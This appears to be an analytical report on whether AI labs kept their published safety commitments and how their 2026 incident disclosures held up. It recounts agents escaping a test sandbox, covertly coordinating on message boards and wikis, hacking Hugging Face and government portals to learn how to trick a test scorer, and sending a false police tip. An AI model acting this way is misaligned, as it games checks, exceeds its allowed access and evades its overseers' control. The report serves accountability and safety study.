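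California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

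If OpenAI promised constant oversight, that timeline would be hard to reconcile with the promise. But whether they conflict depends on the exact words OpenAI used, when it used them and which tests they covered. Until a court weighs the evidence, the claim about oversight is undecided.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Bonta. This number had not become public under SB 53. It comes from one side's description of an admission, and the total depends on what counts as losing control. A brief attempt to reach a blocked website is much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Still, the state probably didn't invent a figure that OpenAI could easily refute with its own letter.

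Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's response to the subpoenas consisted of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Companies often negotiate how much they must hand over, so a partial response doesn't prove concealment. A judge can now decide what OpenAI has to produce.

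OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The claim about other labs could matter in judging whether California is treating OpenAI fairly, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

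The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Separately, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice claimed that OpenAI violated SB 53 by departing from its safety framework. It first made the claim in February, and OpenAI rejected it (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). It made the claim again in September (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

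Federal and European officials are also looking at Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC has subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. The answers officials obtain could become some of the best records on these labs.

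The broadest lawsuit names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed it in San Francisco in November 2026 under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order, not damages, and argue that the labs are building systems the labs can't control. Much of their evidence is the labs' own warnings. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is about a 25 percent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly."

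The case is less useful for judging the labs' honesty than you might expect from its size, because the nonprofits mostly argue that the labs' warnings are true and that the labs should have acted on them. A court could order all five companies to change how they develop AI without finding that any of them had lied.

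## Have AI labs kept their published safety commitments?

AI labs have demonstrably kept some of their safety commitments and openly weakened others, but outsiders cannot verify whether they have kept a large share of them. When a lab appears to have failed, it may have broken a commitment by doing something that the wording in force at the time ruled out. It may instead have rewritten or dropped the commitment before it came due, or it may hold the only evidence of whether it complied. Critics often call all three cases broken promises, although a lab that announces a weaker policy at least gives the public a chance to object.

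### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have experts attack their models to find weaknesses, to guard model weights against theft, and to report publicly what their models can and can't do. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

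Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company scored one point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the other 117, so about a quarter of the scores were debatable.

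Wang and colleagues put the average score at 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 77 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most advanced models, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent.

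The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none of the other five got full marks. (The body of the paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which can't be right. If five companies scored at most two thirds and the rest scored zero, the average could be no higher than 20.8 percent.)

A zero means that a company hasn't published evidence of meeting an indicator, so it doesn't prove that the company broke its word. A lab that satisfies 27 of the 30 indicators but publishes evidence for only 15 would score 50 percent, the same as a lab that satisfies 15 and documents them all. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have a good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, since the description could help a thief. Nearly all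 the zeros are "undecided" on the scale used for public claims.

Some of the zeros may be for things a company never promised. The companies that signed in September 2023 made commitments only about future models more powerful than their best one at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model anyway, and acknowledge that a promise to secure model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models.

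The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got the points for labeling AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 percent. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, and the researchers did not subtract points for contrary behavior. The true share of promises that companies kept could therefore be higher or lower than 52 percent.

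On the individual indicators, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also promotes their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic safety information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

### Promises to pause

The White House commitments didn't require anyone to stop building a dangerous model, but some labs promised in their own safety frameworks to pause development of models that approached specified danger thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a panel of reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated such commitments, which the panel called "moving the goalposts."

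Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. They used 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers relied mainly on what the companies had published and on a survey that five of the nine completed. All three companies that failed were among the four that didn't respond. Their silence may have lowered their grades, as it did in the White House study, although a company that neglects safety also has less to report. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. It argued that it is also risky to let a few companies decide privately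 what is safe.

The grades are poor evidence about whether labs keep their commitments, because a company that had promised nothing could get a failing grade without breaking a promise. The grades also depend on the reviewers' opinions, and several reviewers are known for worrying about advanced AI. But the panel's conclusion about pause commitments depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

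A lab that rewrites a safety threshold may be clarifying it rather than retreating from a commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's safety framework since its previous risk report, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. Labs wrote their first thresholds before anyone had seen models close to reaching them, so some of the early definitions were probably bad. A useful test is whether the lab's current models would have crossed the old threshold. If so, the lab has escaped a duty just as it was about to become burdensome. If not, the change may only have made the wording clearer.

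The labs' old restrictions on military work are closer to a dropped commitment. According to the index, companies that once broadly prohibited such work now seek it, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples. A lab may have good reasons to change its policy on working with an elected government. But anyone who joined or supported the lab because of the old policy has lost what they were promised, even if the lab never violated that policy while it was in force.

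### Eleven months without a filter

In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed a lapse that looks more like a broken commitment. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

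Strictly speaking, the lapse broke a promise only if Anthropic's commitment covered contractors as well as customers. The purpose of the filters suggests it should have, since a contractor could misuse a model as easily as a customer could. The lapse doesn't show that any contractor tried to misuse a model.

Anthropic disclosed the lapse to the public itself. The AI commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to reveal them all. A lab that publishes its lapses will look worse in any list of broken promises than a lab with the same lapses that says nothing.

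### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second accusation against OpenAI, made in September 2026, is more contested. The watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year by failing to follow its own framework. According to Forlini, the company had published no "risk tiers" for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

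The dispute depends on the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. A model in the third tier for loss of control, for example, could escape human control so stealthily that monitoring would not reliably detect it.

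OpenAI says it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers." That is a weaker commitment than the one Forlini reported, which was that OpenAI says it will assign every new model a tier in each of the four categories. OpenAI hasn't defined any tiers for manipulation, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory." It says it publishes details of these assessments "in system cards or in other reporting." A system card is the safety document that OpenAI releases with a model.

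In other passages, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also says that when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category."

The system cards contain no tiers, and Forlini found no sections in them that correspond to the four categories. They do contain evaluations under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which uses different thresholds. Under that framework, OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. This rating roughly corresponds to the third tier, since both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks on its own.

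The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which bears on the same danger. On September 9, five days before Forlini's article, OpenAI expanded that section to explain how one of its tests related to the Hugging Face hack and to warn that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability. OpenAI therefore published relevant evidence, but no rating of how dangerous it thought the model was.

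OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document describes how its practices fit specific legal requirements. That explains why the ratings look different, but OpenAI didn't say whether it ever worked out the tiers.

California's attorney general would first have to establish whether OpenAI's staff assigned tiers before each release. If they did but left the tiers out of the system cards, the dispute is only about publication. The phrase "details of these assessments" doesn't clearly include the tier, although that is the detail most readers would look for. If the staff never assigned tiers, OpenAI would have to argue that doing so wasn't "appropriate and practicable." That argument is weak for cyberattacks, because the company had defined the tiers and tested Astra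 extensively. It's somewhat stronger for loss of control, where the tiers are exploratory, but OpenAI could hardly call assessing that risk inappropriate after its own agents escaped from a test environment in July.

The attorney general would also have to decide how much a vague promise obliges a company to do. If the state accepts "where appropriate and practicable" as an excuse for any lapse, other labs can copy the phrase, and the duty to follow a framework will mean very little. If it interprets every hedge narrowly, labs may promise less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the labs choose the rules themselves.

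In an earlier dispute, in February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. They disagreed partly about whether the wording limited those safeguards to models with a certain degree of autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous, but that they didn't look ambiguous to him.

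Neither critic is neutral, since both Johnston and Calvin have said that OpenAI sent them legal demands for documents. According to Fortune (2025), Johnston described a knock at his door in Oklahoma and a demand for every message about OpenAI's governance and investors. Their history with the company is a reason to check the accusation, which anyone can do because the framework and the system cards are public. The tiers are absent, but it is undecided whether their absence broke a commitment.

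### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than humans. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. No outside record could show whether OpenAI kept this promise, even though its number and deadline make it seem ideal to check.

OpenAI's 20 percent promise applies only to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If it had secured 100,000 chips by then and had a million three years later, it could keep the promise with 20,000 chips, or 2 percent of the later total. OpenAI didn't say how much it had secured, and "secured" could mean chips that were already running or only on order.

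OpenAI would also decide what counted as alignment research. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could honestly count that training as either alignment research or product work. Internal logs of which teams used which chips could settle this, but no agency routinely collects them, and SB 53 doesn't require labs to publish them.

The public evidence consists of testimony. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI disbanded the team that month, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised share. These accounts make it likely that OpenAI was not on course to keep the promise in its first year. They don't prove that OpenAI broke the promise, since the four years run until July 2027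 and other teams could do the work. The commitment is best described as unverifiable, though the evidence leans against OpenAI.

A better pledge would have stated the amount in chip-hours, defined which research counted, and named an outside auditor. Without those details, OpenAI got credit for its pledge in 2023 with little risk that anyone could show it had fallen short.

### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

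Many commitments in a safety framework take effect only when the lab decides that its models have crossed a threshold. Outsiders must therefore check the lab's account of its models to know whether it has kept those commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an unusually good opportunity to do this at Anthropic in 2026.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which METR also read, was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of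 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The best grade for the public statement is "narrowed." It matched Anthropic's best estimate, since 1.97 is below two, but readers would have assumed a wider margin. The margin mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

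METR had much more evidence than the report alone. Its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, though they didn't ask to use the models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

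Most of the team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. An index that combines many tests gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. These estimates are for October, so they can't directly refute what Anthropic wrote about July.

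Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

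Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said that the missing details had commercial value and could help rivals speed up, Brinsa reported. This reason is plausible, since a competitor would want a detailed explanation of how a lab doubled its pace. But a lab could give the same reason for withholding almost any embarrassing fact about its research, and outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting commercial secrets or avoiding embarrassment.

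Reviewers who get more access to a lab may be able to publish less of what they learn. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They had seen only the internal version of the report, so they had little confidential information to reveal. The reviewers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic learned far more but could publish much less of it.

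Even so, METR's review corrected the impression left by Anthropic's public report less than three months after the report came out, and without a lawsuit. Microsoft took longer to correct its account of the stolen key.

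## Have AI labs' own reports of incidents held up?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or misused other organizations' computer systems. Both labs published several accounts, and victims, reporters, evaluators and governments published their own, so readers can compare each lab's reports with what came out later.

A later account widens an earlier one if it adds events, victims or numbers but what the earlier one said is still true. It corrects the earlier one if it replaces a mistaken or misleading detail. It contradicts the earlier one if they can't both be right about an important point.

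### The first statements about Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't know which model powered them. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

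OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they told Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. This account comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

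In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model," had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. It said the models had escaped from a "highly isolated environment" and sought the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and promised more details.

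The statement gave no dates for the attack or its discovery, and it included a misleading sentence: "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The team had discovered what the agents were doing inside OpenAI's network. But Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before OpenAI's alert, and information from Hugging Face helped establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The statement credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack, but it gave readers little reason to suspect that OpenAI had asked the victim whether its own data was safe.

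Reuters soon supplied some of the missing dates. It reported that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a July 25 summary by Moon (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. OpenAI's later report roughly confirms this. The agents reached the internet on July 8, 11 days before the alert, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

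### How the account grew in July and August

On July 28, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, which it didn't name. The agents had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read the other two. The same day, Reuters reported that the agent had also accessed systems at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

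OpenAI also corrected its description of the "pre-release model," saying it was an "internal-only research prototype" that the company had never intended to release. The correction made the incident slightly less alarming for customers, who might have thought the model was about to go on sale.

Hugging Face had to correct its own account too. After publishing a detailed report in late July, it changed the text to clarify that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way." The agent had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running. Hugging Face had little to gain from the original wording, so the correction shows that honest investigators also revise their accounts.

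OpenAI's next disclosure, at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, was much more damaging. Its staff traced the problem back to May. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled the dates from a video of the talk. Agents had begun leaving messages for each other on an internal server that month, first reached the internet on May 26, and overloaded the server on July 4. They had also attacked OpenAI's own systems.

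The technical report of August 26 revealed how much OpenAI's staff had noticed:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and fixed the known weaknesses, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

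OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the message board's significance. It acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

These dates make the July 21 statement look worse. In it, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" 16 days after its own responders found that agents had taken over a server meant to limit their access. Whoever wrote the statement may not have known this, since OpenAI published it only a day after connecting the two incidents. But the August report still says in a heading that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment," which is hard to defend given the report's contents.

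OpenAI also published a shorter account that day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It mentions the team that noticed the agents in May, but its 16-entry timeline omits the June 27 alert. OpenAI disclosed the alert elsewhere, but the omission still matters because more people will probably read the shorter account than the 37-page report.

### What the evaluators found

OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

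OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack mentioned several models but gave no number of agents, and one model can run as thousands of agents at once. METR's figure of roughly 700 agents therefore added to OpenAI's account without contradicting it. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted that figure with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved, but OpenAI had not made that claim.

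The evaluators did contradict OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. METR concluded that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answers. The agents' reasoning indicated that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

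This was an understandable mistake, because nobody could have read a thousand very long transcripts in a day. But OpenAI had introduced part of its explanation with "All evidence suggests," which was too confident for such a new investigation. In its August summary, OpenAI only partly adopts METR's view. It still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but also says that many agents continued the attack days after they had the right answer.

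METR's study doesn't confirm the rest of OpenAI's account. OpenAI limited the study to June 26 through July 13 and excluded its own investigation from the study's scope. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information, although METR said that, apart from the removals noted in the study, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable."

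So the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed in May and June and why they didn't act. This is one of the main issues in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to cheat.

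### The incidents OpenAI didn't announce first

Reporters and a foreign government revealed the next two incidents. A Reuters investigation found that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German site earlier in the year. OpenAI then acknowledged on September 5 that its agents had used wikis, which are websites that anyone can edit, as message boards. The company said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

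On September 23, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for medical statistics without authorization in June and might have affected three other government websites. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) reports that Albanese also described the agency's data as non-sensitive. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what the agent had accessed, and the government objected mainly to the delay.

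OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It notified the agency on September 10, 84 days after the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The agency read it the next day but didn't tell Australia's cyber intelligence service until September 15 or ask OpenAI for details until September 22.

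OpenAI is more responsible for some parts of this delay than others. For the first two months it apparently didn't know about the breach, which shows that its monitoring was poor but not that it hid anything. Then, for nearly four weeks before September 10, OpenAI knew that its agent had entered a government system and didn't tell the government. The Australian government was responsible for part of the delay after that.

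OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a full account. It apologized on September 29 and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had also waited in the Hugging Face case, but in July it published preliminary findings on that attack within a day and promised to "continue to notify service owners directly" about other cases. One difference is that the Hugging Face attack was already public.

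OpenAI published its long August report while it was still keeping the Australian breach from the victim. The report covered a different incident, so leaving out the breach didn't make it false. But readers who took it as a full account of what OpenAI's agents had done to outsiders that summer were wrong, and OpenAI knew enough to correct them.

### Anthropic's reports

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organizations. It hadn't named any of them by the end of September, according to Smalley and Greig. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, reporters had no known victim to ask whether the company's account was complete, which makes the July disclosure the hardest of the labs' accounts to check.

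Anthropic published a second report on October 9, covering incidents it had discovered in late September. In one, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic gave no details about the other government agencies involved, but a State Department official said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public online form. The official added that the department hadn't processed any of them and that nobody had hacked its systems.

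According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the police and the State Department confirmed the incidents, and an official added a number and dates to Anthropic's public account. Anthropic had told the department about the applications on October 8.

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, described what had happened as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems." It demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the affected organizations and the public, and help anyone harmed. It also told all AI companies that disclosing incidents immediately and repairing the damage was "not optional."

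In principle, this demand goes much further than California's law, which didn't require a report on the July hack because it caused no injury or catastrophic damage. But the task force didn't define an incident or name a penalty for not reporting one. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, so its demand may depend more on the labs' agreement than on any law.

On October 25, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Anthropic's model Claude had collected Georgia vote counts during an internal statistics project. Anthropic said that Claude, without being asked, had requested access to a dashboard that normally requires payment. Claude hadn't entered the voter registration system or changed any records.

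Anthropic had apparently already disclosed this case on October 9 without naming the state. According to Wickert and Groves (2026), in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, Anthropic's report mentioned a researcher who had used Claude Mythos 5 to collect public data from an agency's website. Anthropic also wrote that it had notified every agency involved. A source told Curi and Isenstadt that Georgia had known for weeks and had ignored the Trump administration's requests to go public. If so, Georgia's government was partly responsible for the delay in naming the state.

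Georgia's account is milder than Anthropic's. A spokesperson for the secretary of state said that Claude had used publicly available information "just as anyone else in this country can," and that there had been no breach. Curi and Isenstadt had reported that Georgia officials agreed about the paywall. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that officials disputed it two days later and said the data was on a free public website. Both accounts could be true if the same counts were available both behind a paywall and on a free site. Georgia also had a reason to play down the incident, since the midterm elections were about a week away.

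Anthropic classified various incidents in the October report as having "minimal real-world impact." The official accounts support that description for the visa applications and the Georgia data. The description is harder to assess for a false homicide tip, because only the police know how much time they spent on it.

### Who changed the account, and how long it took

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found it | When the lab told the victim | When the public heard |
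|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Australian statistics portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | September 23, from the prime minister |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Not stated | Late September | Not stated | October 9 |
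| Georgia vote counts | Not stated | Not stated | Weeks before October 25 | October 9 without the state's name; October 25 with it |

For the visa applications and the Australian portal, the longest delay was between the event and its discovery. The first visa application went unnoticed for at least four months. After discovering it, Anthropic told the State Department within about two weeks, roughly half the time OpenAI took to tell Australia. The labs supplied most of the discovery dates, and no outsider has verified those dates.

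| First account | Later account | Source of the change | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's team discovered the activity internally | Hugging Face announced the attack first and helped identify the attacker | The press, then the lab | Correction |
| A "pre-release model" took part | It was a research prototype, not meant for release | The lab | Correction |
| Hugging Face was the only victim mentioned | Agents also entered accounts on four other services | The lab, and the press the same day | Widening |
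| The agents escaped during a test | Agents had been getting around controls since May, and some staff had noticed | The lab | Widening |
| No number of agents | About 700 joined the attack | Evaluators | Widening |
| The models were after the test's solutions | They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | Evaluators | Contradiction |
| Hugging Face's report suggested a breach at Modal | Modal's own infrastructure was intact | The victim | Correction |
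| No acknowledgment of the wiki incident | Agents had used wikis as message boards | The press | Widening |
| No public mention of Australia | An agent had entered a government portal | An official body | Widening |
| Anthropic's agents breached at least three organizations | Its models also sent a false police tip and 20 visa applications | The lab, with details from official bodies | Widening |
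| Claude collected public data from an unnamed agency | The agency was in Georgia; the paywall is disputed | The press | Widening |

Later information has expanded the labs' first accounts much more often than it has contradicted them, partly because those accounts made few specific claims that could turn out to be false. For example, if a statement doesn't say how many agents were involved, later information can't contradict it on that point.

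### Unreliable or candid?

A skeptic could argue that these first accounts were unreliable. OpenAI had to add to its account of the Hugging Face incident several times in five weeks, and its staff had known some of the new facts before the first statement. As of July 21, the account did not mention the four other services, the earlier escapes or the ignored warning in June.

The other reading is that the labs were unusually candid, because they published damaging facts they could have kept quiet. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited its researchers back, the second time to fill gaps they had noted in the data. METR also had to correct a mistake of its own. Until its third visit, it thought part of an agent's name was the name of a project phase. An investigation of this size will produce corrections even if everyone involved is honest.

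A disclosure is good evidence of candor only if a less honest company would probably have kept quiet. By that standard, OpenAI's admission of July 21 is fairly weak evidence. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and had reported the attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI would probably have been caught anyway. OpenAI's admission that staff had noticed warning signs in May and June is better evidence, since outsiders apparently knew nothing about them, although OpenAI could expect lawsuits that might expose its internal messages.

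Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is stronger evidence of candor. There is no sign that the State Department had traced the applications to an AI lab before Anthropic called. The same may be true of the Georgia data, and Anthropic's account of it was less flattering to the company than the state's. Similar disclosures will be weaker evidence from now on because the White House has demanded them.

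Both readings can be right. The labs' first accounts were unreliable about the size of an incident, but we'd expect an honest investigation to produce most of what OpenAI added to its account during July and August. OpenAI also corrected itself much faster than Microsoft did over the stolen key. The Australian case is more like Cruise's crash reports, because OpenAI already had the most important fact and didn't pass it on.

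Critics who treat every new disclosure as proof of dishonesty could also make labs less willing to disclose. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in had affected how it drafted and edited its report, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on a lab's cooperation has a reason to word its criticism gently.

### Incidents that nobody has found or disclosed

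Neither reading helps much with incidents that are still unknown. OpenAI found the Australian breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search older records. Anthropic found the May visa application months later. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how thoroughly each lab has searched, and a lab with no reported incidents may not have looked.

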